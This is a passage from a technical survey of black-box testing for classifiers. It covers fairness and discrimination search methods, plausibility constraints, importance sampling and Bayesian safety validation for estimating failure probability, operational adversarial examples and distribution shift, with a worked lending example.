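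An audit like this estimates a rate and does not search for the inputs that cause it. It also requires a pool of suitable records. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) similarly assumes that the auditor knows the true label and group of every record in the pool. A search for failure regions has to generate new inputs. Without the training data, the tester must build the plausibility model from another source, such as a public survey of household finances. If the lender's applicants are younger or poorer than the people surveyed, the model will misjudge which applicants are common.

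Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat the classifier as fixed, but a deployed one may change during the test. Suppose the lender raises its threshold for approval from 2 to 2.2. A 30-year-old with a score of 2 gets the loan before the update, and a 40-year-old with the same finances is refused afterwards. The pair looks like age discrimination even though the classifier treats both ages alike. Sending the two applications together makes this less likely. The tester can also resend a fixed set of inputs from time to time to detect updates. If an update changes 2 per cent of decisions, a random set of 100 inputs has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of revealing it.

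### Rejection, repair and latent search

The simplest way to enforce constraints is to reject proposals that break them. The check runs on the tester's own computer, so it uses no queries. If 200 of 10,000 proposals pass, the tester sends only those 200. If the tester instead sent 200 of the 10,000 without checking, only about 4 of them would pass. If the classifier is wrong on 5 per cent of plausible inputs, the tester would find 10 such errors on average with the check and 0.2 without it. This advantage depends on proposals being quick to generate and on the check not discarding inputs that matter.

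Rejection works poorly when a constraint is an exact equation. If a search draws the lender's debt ratio (R) at random from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, only about one proposal in a hundred will match the debt payments (D) and income (I). Repairing the proposal by computing R from D and I works better, but a repair can undo the search's change. If the search lowers our applicant's ratio from 0.30 to 0.20, recomputing R gives back the original applicant. Lowering D to 0.8 to match the new ratio instead gives a different applicant who could exist.

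Clipping, another common repair, moves an out-of-range value to the nearest allowed one, which can distort the sample. For example, if a search proposes every whole-number age from 8 to 27 equally often and the minimum is 18, 55 per cent of the proposals have an age of 18 after clipping. Clipping also treats each feature separately, so it cannot restore a relation between features.

A latent search varies a generative model's code and so wastes few proposals. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, note that this can preserve plausibility better than changing the input directly. The generated inputs can still break exact rules, so it helps to combine the methods by generating an applicant from a code, recomputing R, and rejecting the applicant if it still breaks a rule.

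In a test for discrimination, the plausibility check has to cover both records in each pair. Dahal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TabChange* that fairness testers, including *Latent Imitator*, change only the protected feature, even when the first record came from a method designed to produce natural ones. They mined rules from several datasets and counted how many records still obeyed them after such a change. More than 99 per cent did in data about criminal defendants, but in German credit data only 43 per cent did after a change of age and 45 per cent after a change of sex. In a synthetic dataset with strong links between features, nearly all the changed records broke the rules.

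The credit result is surprising because no single feature in that dataset was strongly related to age or sex. Some of the broken rules may involve combinations of features, and others may reflect gaps in a dataset of only 1,000 people. When other features are strongly related to the protected feature, TabChange removes the protected feature from the latent code, then generates a new record with the other value and adjusts the related features to fit. When TabChange changed sex in the older census data, 99.8 per cent of records remained natural. But the original and new records differ in more than sex, so a different decision is no longer clear evidence that the classifier uses sex directly.

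### Evolutionary search

Constraints limit which inputs a tester may send, but something still has to choose among them. An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, favours the most promising ones, and combines and alters them to produce the next population. Quan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Global Search*, use one to find discriminatory cases, which are inputs whose decision changes when only a protected feature changes. Their method, GRFT, takes a record from the training data and randomly changes its unprotected features to create the first population. It then repeats these steps:

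1. Query the classifier with each candidate and with its partners, which differ from it only in protected features. The candidate's fitness is the total difference between its output probabilities and theirs.
2. Draw two random groups from the fittest 10 per cent and choose the best candidate in each as a parent.
3. Create a new candidate by exchanging some feature values between the parents.
4. Raise or lower a few unprotected features at random, and clip any value that leaves its allowed range.

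Once this finds a discriminatory case, GRFT explores its neighbours by changing one unprotected feature at a time.

The search needs scores that indicate how close a candidate is to failing. Suppose the lender reports a probability of approval equal to 1/(1 + e²⁻ˢ), where s is the applicant's score. The penalty for being under 25 lowers this probability by 0.087 when it reduces the score from 1 to 0.5, and by 0.124 when it reduces the score from 2.25 to 1.75. Fitness therefore rises towards the threshold of 2, where the failures are. If the lender returned only labels, fitness would be zero everywhere outside the failure region, and the search would have nothing to guide it until it found a failure.

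How a search divides its steps among starting cases also affects what it finds. Quan and colleagues gave three gradient-based methods 100,000 steps each to search around known discriminatory cases. When the methods spread those steps over 500 starting cases instead of 100, they found 56 to 61 per cent more discriminatory cases. The comparison did not include the effort of finding the starting cases, and no plausibility constraint changed between the runs.

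### Bayesian optimisation with a surrogate

A population of candidates uses up queries quickly. Bayesian optimisation suits smaller query budgets because it fits a surrogate model to all the answers so far and uses this model to choose each new query. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) applies it to counterfactual explanations. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, which can learn from labels alone and assumes that similar inputs tend to get similar answers. For any input x′, the surrogate estimates the probability p̂(x′) of the desired label and how uncertain that estimate is.

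ACE first queries a small initial sample, usually 30 inputs, and fits the surrogate. It then looks for an input with a low cost

J(x′) = d(x, x′) + λ|p̂(x′) − 0.5| + βg(x′ − x).

The first two terms work as in the 2017 counterfactual method, except that the target is the estimated decision boundary. The last term penalises changing many features. Features such as age stay fixed. ACE also rejects any candidate that lies in a much sparser area than its nearest neighbours in a reference dataset. None of these calculations uses a query.

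The multiplier λ again starts low and rises. Suppose the surrogate gives our applicant an approval probability of 0.3 if she lowers D by 0.2, and 0.5 if she lowers it by 0.4. Ignoring its last term, the objective is 0.3 for the smaller change and 0.4 for the larger one when λ is 0.5, so the smaller change is better. When λ is 10, the values are 2.2 and 0.4, so the larger change, which reaches the boundary, is better.

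ACE queries the candidate with the highest expected improvement, E[max(0, J* − J(x′))], where J* is the lowest cost found so far. If J* is 1, a candidate that certainly costs 0.9 has an expected improvement of 0.1. A candidate that is equally likely to cost 0.4 or 1.6 has an expected improvement of 0.3, so ACE queries it first despite its higher average cost. After each query, ACE refits the surrogate, raises λ and chooses again.

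Categorical features require an extra step because an optimiser can't move smoothly from one occupation to another. ACE first treats them as continuous numbers. It then splits the problem into smaller ones that restrict each category to whole values, optimises the continuous features in each, and keeps the best candidate. When the search converges, ACE evaluates the surrogate at 8,000 points and, from those near the estimated boundary, picks the one closest to the original input. It repeats the process as long as this yields a closer counterfactual.

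Guerrero and Rojas compared ACE with three other methods by explaining 100 random inputs from each of seven datasets. The classifiers were random forests.

| Method | How it searches | Average queries per input, by dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Bayesian optimisation | 56 to 73 |
| BayCon | Bayesian optimisation | 840 to 3,730 |
| MOC | Evolution | 226 to 1,753 |
| Growing Spheres | Random points at increasing distances | 1,005 to 330,674 |

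ACE used fewer queries, but its counterfactuals were sometimes further from the original input. On data about blood donors, their average distance was 1.83, compared with 0.82 for BayCon's. ACE's counterfactuals scored much higher for plausibility (0.85 against 0.32), but that score uses the same outlier measure that ACE uses to reject candidates.

A counterfactual from ACE can be a good place to start looking for a failure, though it is not yet one itself. Starting from our refused applicant, ACE should find an applicant with debt payments near 0.8 whom the lender barely approves. One more query, with the age changed to 24, would expose the age fault. At about 60 queries per counterfactual, a budget of 10,000 queries would allow roughly 160 attempts.

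### Latent Imitator

*Latent Imitator* also looks for discriminatory cases near the decision boundary, but fits its surrogate in the latent space of a generative model. The generator learns from the same dataset as the classifier, which takes about 13 minutes for a table. The search then has these steps:

1. Draw a million random codes, generate a person from each, and record the classifier's label and score.
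2. Keep the codes whose predictions have a confidence above 0.7, and resample them to get 50,000 for each label.
3. Fit a flat boundary, wᵀz + b = 0, that separates the codes z of the two groups.
4. Move each of the million original codes straight onto this boundary: z₀ = z − w(wᵀz + b)/‖w‖².
5. Add two more codes, 0.3 to either side of z₀, because the classifier's real boundary may not be flat.
6. Generate a person from each of the three codes in turn and change the protected feature, stopping if the decision changes.

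Suppose the code has two numbers, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and z = (3, 4). Then wᵀz + b is 20 and ‖w‖² is 25, so subtracting 0.8w moves the code to (0.6, 0.8). The two extra codes are (0.78, 1.04) and (0.42, 0.56). Earlier methods take many small steps toward the boundary and compute a direction for each, whereas this method needs only one short calculation.

The experiments covered income, credit, bank marketing and medical spending data, and three types of classifier. Each search could run for one hour and try up to a million test cases. Averaged over all comparisons with six earlier methods, *Latent Imitator* found 9.42 times as many discriminatory cases, worked 8.71 times as fast, and had a naturalness score 19.65 percentage points higher. The table gives averages for neural networks over seven combinations of dataset and protected feature.

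| Method | Needs gradients? | Discriminatory cases | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEQUITAS | No | 2,451 | 58% |
| SG | No | 8,121 | 49% |
| ExpGA | No | 49,981 | 55% |
| ADF | Yes | 7,987 | 69% |
| EIDIG | Yes | 8,222 | 69% |
| NeuronFair | Yes | 8,301 | 69% |
| *Latent Imitator* | No | 149,711 | 81% |

The naturalness score measures how well the generated cases as a group match the original data in the distribution of each feature and the relations between pairs of features. It does not test whether each person could exist, so a few applicants with impossible debt ratios would hardly affect it. Neither would partners that become unnatural when the protected feature changes.

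The researchers also retrained the neural networks on the original data plus generated cases equal to 30 per cent of its size. With cases from *Latent Imitator*, the share of random inputs that were discriminatory fell by 45.67 per cent on average, and the share of original records by 32.81 per cent. On the bank data, these cases reduced the share of discriminatory original records from 28 to 17 per cent, while cases from NeuronFair and ExpGA reduced it only to about 26 per cent. Accuracy usually fell slightly after retraining.

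The effect on differences between groups was smaller. The gap in approval rates fell by 9.86 per cent on average, and a measure combining the gaps in true and false positive rates fell by 28.38 per cent. In absolute terms, the improvements were only about 0.02 and 0.03.

### Separating the constraint from the search

The retraining results are the best evidence here that plausible cases are more useful, because every method supplied the same number of cases. But the cases also differed in variety and in distance from the decision boundary, so plausibility may not explain the whole gain.

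The number of cases found is weaker evidence because most searches ran for the full hour. In those runs, that number is the speed multiplied by 3,600 seconds, so the figures of 9.42 and 8.71 largely measure the same thing. Naturalness does not explain the ranking either, since ExpGA found about six times as many cases as the gradient-based methods even though its cases were less natural.

A further experiment on the income data shows how much the search procedure contributed. With the two extra codes switched off, *Latent Imitator* found 56,637 cases on average using the fitted boundary and 8,418 using a random one. Adding the extra codes raised the total to about 122,000. Every proposal came from the same generator, so the 14-fold increase from 8,418 to 122,000 comes from choosing better points in the latent space.

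The published figures also suggest that much simpler tests might have done nearly as well per attempt. On the medical data, the search finished in under 40 minutes, so it presumably reached its limit of a million test cases. It found 109,701 discriminatory cases, which would be about 11 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent of random inputs and 11.7 per cent of the original records. For sex in the credit data, the rates were 16.5 per cent for the search, 14.1 per cent for random inputs and 15.5 per cent for the original records. A tester who held the original records could therefore have changed the protected feature in each and found failures at about the same rate, without a generator. These failures would involve real people but would be far fewer, about 1,800 in the medical data and 93 in the credit data.

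The method also requires more than most outside testers have. It needs scores to select confident predictions, and it trains its generator on the classifier's own dataset. It also makes a million queries before testing anyone. These would have cost about $2,400 at the 2018 price that Ilyas and colleagues reported, and many services would block that many.

### Comparisons with equal query budgets

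Jiang and colleagues designed BREAM for a tester who sees only labels and has no training data. It starts with 500 random inputs and trains a small neural network, the shadow model, to imitate the classifier's answers. It uses the shadow model's gradients to choose more inputs to query, then retrains the model on the enlarged set. It also uses the gradients to search for discriminatory cases. As answers accumulate, BREAM divides the inputs into clusters, trains a separate shadow model for each, and searches more intensively where it has found more failures. It checks every suspected case on the real classifier.

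Each method had 50,000 queries on six combinations of dataset and protected feature. BREAM found between 5 and 14 times as many discriminatory cases as AEQUITAS, and on average 99 per cent as many as ADF, which had access to the classifier's real gradients. SG did worst because it spends many queries on explaining individual decisions before it generates any tests. BREAM keeps each feature within its allowed range but has no model of plausible combinations, so its roughly tenfold gain over AEQUITAS came entirely from a better search.

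For sex in the income data, BREAM found 17,357 cases with 50,000 queries, or about 3 queries per case. *Latent Imitator* found 86,065 with at least two million queries, or at least 23 per case. The comparison is rough because the networks were similar in design but not identical, and BREAM's cases may include many impossible people. If fewer than about one in eight of them were plausible, BREAM's advantage would disappear.

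Later methods have mostly continued to improve the search. *MAFT* (2024) estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs, and *Approximation guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* samples paths through decision trees that approximate the classifier. The tree method was 3.42 times as efficient as ExpGA, and its cases were 1.16 times as diverse. In *Cobweb*, Guo, Zhao and Song (2025) argue that searching around known starting points leaves much of the input space unexplored.

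GRFT, which does not use a generative model to keep its candidates plausible, found more discriminatory cases in less time than all its competitors, including *Latent Imitator*. Quan and colleagues also tested classifiers already repaired for fairness, where some earlier methods found very few cases. NeuronFair, for example, needed 3,324 seconds to find 148 cases in one set of repaired models. Results on unrepaired classifiers, where even random inputs often fail, can therefore make a search look better than it is.

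None of these comparisons runs the same search with and without a plausibility constraint on an equal number of queries. BREAM would suit that experiment. One version would send every proposed pair to the classifier, and the other would first discard pairs in which either person was implausible. After 50,000 queries each, a separate plausibility model or human judges could count how many distinct, realistic failures each version had found.

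## From single errors to regions and their probability in use

Most of the comparisons so far score a search by how many failures it finds, so a failure that thousands of people will meet counts the same as one that nobody will. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. To distinguish these two kinds of fault, a tester has to estimate how often inputs from each failure region occur in use.

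### Three tasks for a tester

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks in testing a system for failures. Their survey covers systems such as cars and aircraft, but the definitions also fit classifiers. In the table, F is the set of inputs on which the classifier fails and p(x) is the operational distribution.

| Task | What the tester looks for | Answer for the lender's age fault |
|---|---|---|
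| Find any failure | Any x in F | A 24-year-old with an income of 4 and debt payments of 0.8 |
| Find the most likely failure | The x in F with the highest p(x) | The most common finances inside the failure band |
| Estimate the failure probability | The total of p(x) over all x in F | The share of applicants who fall inside the band |

The first task ignores p(x). Adding a plausibility filter, such as a density threshold, uses p(x) only to include or exclude each failure. Two failures that pass the filter count equally, even if one is a thousand times as common as the other, and failures just below the threshold are excluded even if together they are common enough to matter. The second and third tasks use p(x) as a weight, so they account for how common each failure is.

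For the second task, Corso and colleagues describe a search that minimises c(x) − λp(x), where c(x) measures how far the system is from failing and λ sets how strongly the search favours common inputs. Another version first looks for any failure and uses p(x) only after finding one. The third task, estimating the failure probability, is the hardest, but it also yields answers to the other two, because the tester collects failures along the way and can pick out the one with the highest p(x).

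### Reweighting the errors

Suppose a classifier fails in exactly two regions, and p(x) is constant within each. A tester sends it 1,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the input space.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the input space | 10% | 0.5% |
| Probability in use | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Expected errors in 1,000 uniform queries | 100 | 5 |
| Weight of each error | 0.001 | 1.6 |
| Contribution to the estimated failure probability | 0.01% | 0.80% |

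Judging by the counts, the tester would repair region A first, but region B causes 80 times as many errors in use. The weights in the table correct for this. Each is the probability of the region in use divided by its probability under the tester's own sampling, so an error in B has a weight of 0.008/0.005 = 1.6. This correction, known as importance sampling, estimates the failure probability as

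P̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · 1[xᵢ ∈ F],

where q(x) is the distribution the tester samples from, called the proposal, and 1[xᵢ ∈ F] is 1 if the input fails and 0 if it doesn't. Here the estimate is (100 × 0.001 + 5 × 1.6)/1,000 = 0.81 per cent, which is the true value. A filter gives a less stable answer. If it is strict enough to exclude A, the tester sees only B. If it lets both regions through, A still looks 20 times as important as B.

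The reweighted estimate is right on average, but it depends mainly on about five errors in B, and another run might find three or eight. It is typically off by 0.36 percentage points. Drawing the 1,000 inputs directly from p(x) would do slightly better, with estimates typically off by 0.28 points. A tester who already knew roughly where B was could reduce this to 0.05 points by drawing half the inputs from B and half from p(x). Matching that accuracy with direct draws alone would take about 30,000 inputs.

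The half drawn from p(x) protects against missing failures outside B. A tester who sent every query to B would estimate exactly 0.80 per cent and never find A. Sampling A too rarely is also risky. If the proposal gave A a one-in-a-million chance, an error there would have a weight of 100, and one such error among 1,000 queries would add 10 percentage points to the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

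Recent work applies the same method to language models, where a very rare failure can still happen often because so many people use them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that language models' failures concentrate in parts of the space of test questions. Its method learns a proposal distribution by repeatedly sampling questions and shifting towards those the model gets wrong, then mixes it with the original distribution to keep the importance weights bounded. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer.

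### Bayesian safety validation

A tester usually has to find the failure regions and estimate their probability with the same queries. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this that requires only a pass-or-fail result for each input. Like ACE, it uses a Gaussian process as its surrogate, but the surrogate predicts failure instead of the classifier's label.

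The surrogate can't learn the answers 0 and 1 directly, because its predictions could then fall outside that range. It therefore fits the log-odds of the answers, after moving them slightly away from 0 and 1, where the log-odds would be infinite. It then converts its predictions back into probabilities. Let e(x) be the estimated probability that x fails, and σ(x) the uncertainty of the prediction. In round t, the method chooses three inputs:

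1. **Uncertainty.** It picks the x with the highest σ(x) · p(x)^(1/αt), where α is a constant. This looks for failure regions in places the search has not yet explored.
2. **Boundary.** It picks the x with the highest [e(x)(1 − e(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] · p(x)^(1/αt). The product e(x)(1 − e(x)) peaks at 0.25 when e(x) is 0.5, so this rule traces the edges of the regions.
3. **Likely failures.** It computes h(x) = e(x) + 0.1σ(x) and considers only inputs for which h(x) is at least 0.5. From these it draws one at random, with probability proportional to h(x)p(x).

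The tester runs the three inputs through the system, refits the surrogate and starts the next round.

The exponent 1/αt makes the first two rules favour common inputs less with each round. Take α = 1 and two inputs, one 10,000 times as common as the other. The more common input is favoured by a factor of 10,000 in the first round, 10 in the fourth and only 1.26 in the fortieth. This search therefore eventually reaches the rarer input, whereas a filter would permanently exclude it if it fell below the threshold. The third rule keeps p(x) at full strength throughout because it is meant to sample the failures that matter most in use.

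After the last round, the method estimates the failure probability from a grid of 500 × 500 points:

P̂ = Σᵢ p(xᵢ) · 1[e(xᵢ) ≥ 0.5] / Σᵢ p(xᵢ).

This is importance sampling with the grid as the proposal distribution. It needs no more queries because it uses the surrogate's predictions in place of the classifier's outputs, so the estimate is only as accurate as the surrogate's map of the failure regions. For systems that can give different outputs for the same input, the method instead reweights the observed outputs.

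The lender's age fault suits this method. The tester can search over income I and debt payments D, compute R from them, and count a failure when a 25-year-old with those finances gets the loan and a 24-year-old does not. Each point takes two queries. The uncertainty rule would begin with common finances. After it found the failure band, the boundary rule would trace the two edges, where I − 10D/I equals 2 and 2.5. If p(x) described the finances of applicants under 25, the final estimate would be the share of them who are denied a loan because of their age.

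### Results on test problems and a runway detector

Moss and colleagues first tested their rules on three artificial problems with known failure probabilities. They compared them with four methods that choose inputs without using the answers, such as a regular grid or uniform random points. Each method had 999 queries.

| Failure regions | Queries that failed: other methods | Queries that failed: Bayesian safety validation | Error in the estimate: best other method | Error in the estimate: Bayesian safety validation |
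|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large region, very rare in use | 33–34% | 59% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Two separate squares | 4–5% | 48% | 17% | 0.7% |
| Three smooth regions | 4–6% | 46% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The first problem resembles region A. About a third of the input space leads to failure, but these inputs are so rare in use that sampling from p(x) produced no estimate after about 250,000 draws.

All the methods used the same surrogate and the same final calculation, so the differences in their results come from the choice of queries. But the new rules choose queries using both earlier answers and p(x), while the other methods use neither, so the comparison doesn't show how much p(x) contributes by itself.

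A further test on the two squares, with 90 queries, tried the rules separately and together. The likely-failures rule alone found the most failures, in 71 per cent of queries, but its estimate of the probability of failure had an error of 22 per cent. With the uncertainty rule alone, 4 per cent of queries failed and the error was about 4 per cent. With all three rules together, 30 per cent of queries failed and the error was 3.6 per cent.

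The main case study was a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. Moss and colleagues searched over the angle of approach and the distance to the runway instead of over pixels, and a flight simulator drew the image for each combination. The runway's position in the simulator was known, so any image in which the network missed the runway was a failure. The operational distribution was centred on an angle of 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and gave more weight to short distances.

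Of 999 images, 571 were failures, in several separate regions. The estimated failure probability was 0.58 per cent and settled after just over 400 images. Sampling 999 images directly from the operational distribution would have found about 6 failures. Nobody knows the true probability for this system, so the study can't show how accurate the estimate was. The study tested a prototype, and Moss and colleagues were using the results to supplement the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

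They warn that the estimate depends heavily on the chosen operational distribution. Suppose the detector failed at every angle above 4.5 degrees. Increasing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.6 degrees would raise the share of approaches that steep from 0.13 to 0.62 per cent. Typical approaches would look much the same with either standard deviation, so a tester would need a lot of flight data to tell which value was right.

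### Why two inputs are easier than many

With two inputs, 1,000 points can form a grid with about 32 values along each axis. With ten inputs, the same number of points allows only about two values per axis, so most of the space is far from any queried point and the surrogate's predictions there are guesses. The 500 × 500 grid for the final estimate has 250,000 points, but a similar grid in ten dimensions would have about 10²⁷. Adding queries also makes the surrogate slower to fit. Fitting time grows with the cube of the number of queries, so ten times as many queries take about 1,000 times as long.

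Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) note in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that the variance of importance sampling estimates grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the features are independent, an input's weight is the product of one factor per feature. Suppose each factor averages 1 and its square averages 1.5. The squared weight then averages 2.25 for two features and about 3,300 for twenty, so a few inputs with very large weights dominate the estimate.

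Delecki and colleagues reduce the problem for systems that act over time by learning a proposal for a single time step, given the system's current state. They tested it on four simulated systems with failure probabilities between 2 and 7 in 100,000. With 50,000 simulations, their estimates were off by 6 to 18 per cent on average, compared with 28 to 81 per cent for direct sampling and 22 to 113 per cent for the simpler cross-entropy method. On one system, a pendulum that could fall left or right, the cross-entropy method sampled falls in only one direction and underestimated the failure probability by about half.

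A classifier that makes one decision per input has no time steps to separate, so a tester has to reduce the number of dimensions in another way. The tester can search a few meaningful settings, as in the runway study, if a simulator can turn them into realistic inputs, or can search the latent space of a generative model.

### Operational adversarial examples

Other researchers start from real inputs and look for errors near the most common ones. Zhao and colleagues define an operational adversarial example as one with a relatively high chance of occurring in use. This is a stricter requirement than realism, since a loan application from a 97-year-old surgeon could be realistic and still never reach our lender.

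Zhao and colleagues propose a five-step method. The tester learns the operational distribution, selects common inputs that also seem easy to misclassify, searches around them for realistic errors, retrains the classifier on those errors, and measures its reliability again. The last four steps repeat until the classifier is reliable enough.

For the measurement, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* divides the input space into small cells, estimates the error rate λᵢ in each, and weights it by the cell's probability in use:

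λ = Σᵢ pᵢλᵢ.

Weighting cells by how common their inputs are can raise or lower the estimated error rate. In an example with two inputs, the plain average over cells was 0.30 per cent and the weighted rate was 0.49 per cent, because the classifier made most of its mistakes where inputs were common. On handwritten digits, the plain average was 10.7 per cent and the weighted rate was 3.7 per cent.

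The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the paper suggests examining only the most probable ones, for example until they cover 99 per cent of use. A cautious tester would then assume that the classifier is always wrong on the remaining 1 per cent, and so could never report an error rate below 1 per cent. If a cell contains no labelled example, the method takes the classifier's most frequent answer there as the correct one, so a cell where the classifier was always wrong in the same way would count as free of errors. The paper acknowledges that such regions would need another method, possibly with people labelling the inputs.

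### Hierarchical distribution-aware testing

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, turned the idea of operational adversarial examples into a search for errors on images. They split the operational distribution into two levels:

p(x) = ∫ p_local(x | z) p_global(z) dz.

The code z describes the main features of an image, p_global says how common those features are, and p_local says how the pixels vary among images that share them. The search has five steps:

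1. Encode the training images with an autoencoder, and estimate p_global from the density of the codes.
2. For each test image, measure how easily the classifier might change its answer. A tester who sees only scores can compare the image's scores with those of every image in another class. A small gap to the closest match suggests a fragile answer.
3. Rank the test images by density multiplied by fragility, and start from the highest.
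4. Create changed versions of each starting image in which no pixel moves by more than r. Images from different classes are at least 2r apart in the data, so such a small change should preserve the label.
5. Improve these versions with an evolutionary search. It first favours those closest to being misclassified. Once most of them are misclassified, it also favours changes that are hard to see.

The researchers retrained classifiers on errors found by this search and several others. They then tested the classifiers on 10,000 new altered images that the original classifiers had misclassified. The table shows the results for handwritten digits and house numbers after retraining on 5,000 generated images.

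| Source of the errors | Altered digits correct | Ordinary digits correct | Altered house numbers correct | Ordinary house numbers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0% | 98.7% | 0% | 94.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, limited only by size | 84.1% | 97.1% | 72.9% | 81.4% |
| Search with an outlier filter | 45.7% | 97.9% | 16.2% | 80.2% |
| Random search in latent space | 47.3% | 97.4% | 20.6% | 82.3% |
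| Hierarchical search | 96.7% | 98.4% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

The hierarchical search did best on the altered images and reduced ordinary accuracy less than the other methods shown. But the unconstrained attack came second on altered images, well ahead of the two methods that considered plausibility without preserving labels. Random search in latent space changed digits by 0.56 on average, more than five times the limit r of 0.1. Huang and colleagues show that some of the resulting images looked like a different digit. If the retraining used the original labels for such images, the classifier may have learned to make mistakes.

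The test probably favours the hierarchical search, because the researchers made the altered test images using criteria similar to the search's own for how images vary locally. Retraining also increased errors on ordinary images in every case. On house numbers, the error rate rose from 5.1 to 11.3 per cent. Based on the figures in the table, the retrained classifier would make fewer errors overall only if more than about 7 per cent of the inputs in use were altered like the test images. This threshold is about 16 per cent for the unconstrained attack. On digits, the threshold for the hierarchical search is only 0.3 per cent.

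The method's success at finding errors depends partly on its starting images. Projected gradient descent found errors for 42 per cent of digits chosen at random and 79 per cent of the digits ranked highest by density and fragility. The ranked digits also came from areas more than eight times as dense. The higher success rate presumably comes from the fragility score, since common images are not necessarily easy to misclassify, but the experiment did not separate the effects of fragility and density.

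The search needs no access to the classifier's internals, but it needs far more queries than most outside testers can make. It kept 1,000 candidates for up to 500 rounds, which could require half a million queries for each starting image.

### When the operational distribution is unknown or changes

All these results depend on p(x), which a tester rarely knows. Huang and colleagues assume that inputs in use follow the same distribution as the training data, but Zhao and colleagues point out that people often collect equal amounts of training data from each class, whatever the proportions in use. Suppose half the people in the lender's training data failed to repay, compared with one in ten actual applicants. A distribution learned from that data would give people who fail to repay five times their true weight.

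One reply is that estimating p(x) doesn't require knowing the right answers. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* suggests using unlabelled records from earlier applications, simulations, or the inputs that arrive after deployment. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) is an early example of testing with field data. It considers a hospital that can easily collect scans but may need biopsies to label them. By choosing scans that represent the whole collection, its method needed about half as many labels as random selection for the same precision. But the method reads the network's inner layers, and an outside tester has access to neither those layers nor the hospital's scans.

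A second reply is that a map of failure regions remains useful when p(x) changes. If region A's probability rises from 0.01 to 1 per cent and B's stays at 0.8 per cent, the failure probability rises from 0.81 to 1.8 per cent. The tester can calculate this without querying the classifier again, but only if the original search kept its results for A instead of filtering them out as implausible. Zhao argues that two users of the same software can have different failure rates because they send it different inputs. Two lenders with the same classifier could therefore use the same map, but each would need to weight the regions by their probability among its own inputs.

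Measures of how much p(x) has changed can be misleading. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) compares the share of use in each scenario at release, ωₛ, with its later share, ωₛ′:

Δ = ½ Σₛ |ωₛ′ − ωₛ|.

In the example above, the failure probability has more than doubled, but Δ is only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A large Δ could be harmless if the classifier does equally well in all the affected scenarios. In one case from the paper, success rates in four scenarios stay fixed at 98, 95, 86 and 94 per cent, but a different mix of scenarios lowers overall success from 96.2 to 94.25 per cent.

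Reweighting works only if the correct label for each input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where p(x) changes, from concept shift, where the correct label for a given x changes. In a recession, more people with low incomes may apply, which is a covariate shift. People with the same finances as before may also become less likely to repay, which is a concept shift. The tester then has to decide again which approvals are errors. The age fault would still be a fault, because the lender's policy on age doesn't depend on who repays.

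The tester also has to notice that something has changed. *Suitability Filter* (2025) tests whether a classifier's accuracy has dropped, using unlabelled data from the classifier's user. On one set of satellite images, it detected every drop of more than 3 per cent. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that two monitoring tools detected changes more often when they examined more images at a time. Detecting a change in the probability of a small region takes an especially large sample. If region B's probability doubled, the expected number of inputs from it among 100 new ones would rise from 0.8 to 1.6, which is too small a difference to notice. Among 10,000, the expected number would rise from 80 to 160, but waiting for 10,000 inputs delays the warning.

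A lending classifier can change p(x), for instance if people it tends to refuse stop applying. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) lists such feedback, economic cycles and new regulations among the causes of change in credit and fraud data. It treats updating a classifier as a trade-off between steady reliability and the cost of interventions, and compares retraining on a fixed schedule with intervening only when the data have drifted far enough.

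When p(x) is uncertain, a range conveys that uncertainty better than a single number. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a range of reliability based on several possible starting assumptions. A tester can do something similar with failure regions. If region A's probability is between 0 and 1 per cent and region B's is between 0.4 and 1.6 per cent, the failure probability is between 0.4 and 2.6 per cent.

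Even an accurate p(x) can hide harm to a small group, as a density cut-off can, so the tester should also calculate the failure probability within each group. If everyone in region A belonged to a group that made up 0.1 per cent of applicants, the region's original probability of 0.01 per cent would mean errors for a tenth of that group.

Zhao and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their method because a probability distribution can hardly describe what attackers will do. A test for attacks therefore shouldn't give less weight to failures that have been rare in the past.

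## Image classifiers: errors on and off the data distribution

With real data, a tester can only estimate which inputs are plausible, so search results may depend on the estimate as much as on the classifier. In 2018, Stutz and colleagues avoided this problem with a simulator that draws images of the letters A to J. The data distribution consists of exactly the images the simulator can draw, so they could directly compare errors on and off the distribution. They then repeated the comparison on real images.

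### Unconstrained errors leave the distribution

Both searches used the classifier's gradients. One could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other could change only the simulator's settings, such as the letter's position and rotation, so its images stayed on the data distribution.

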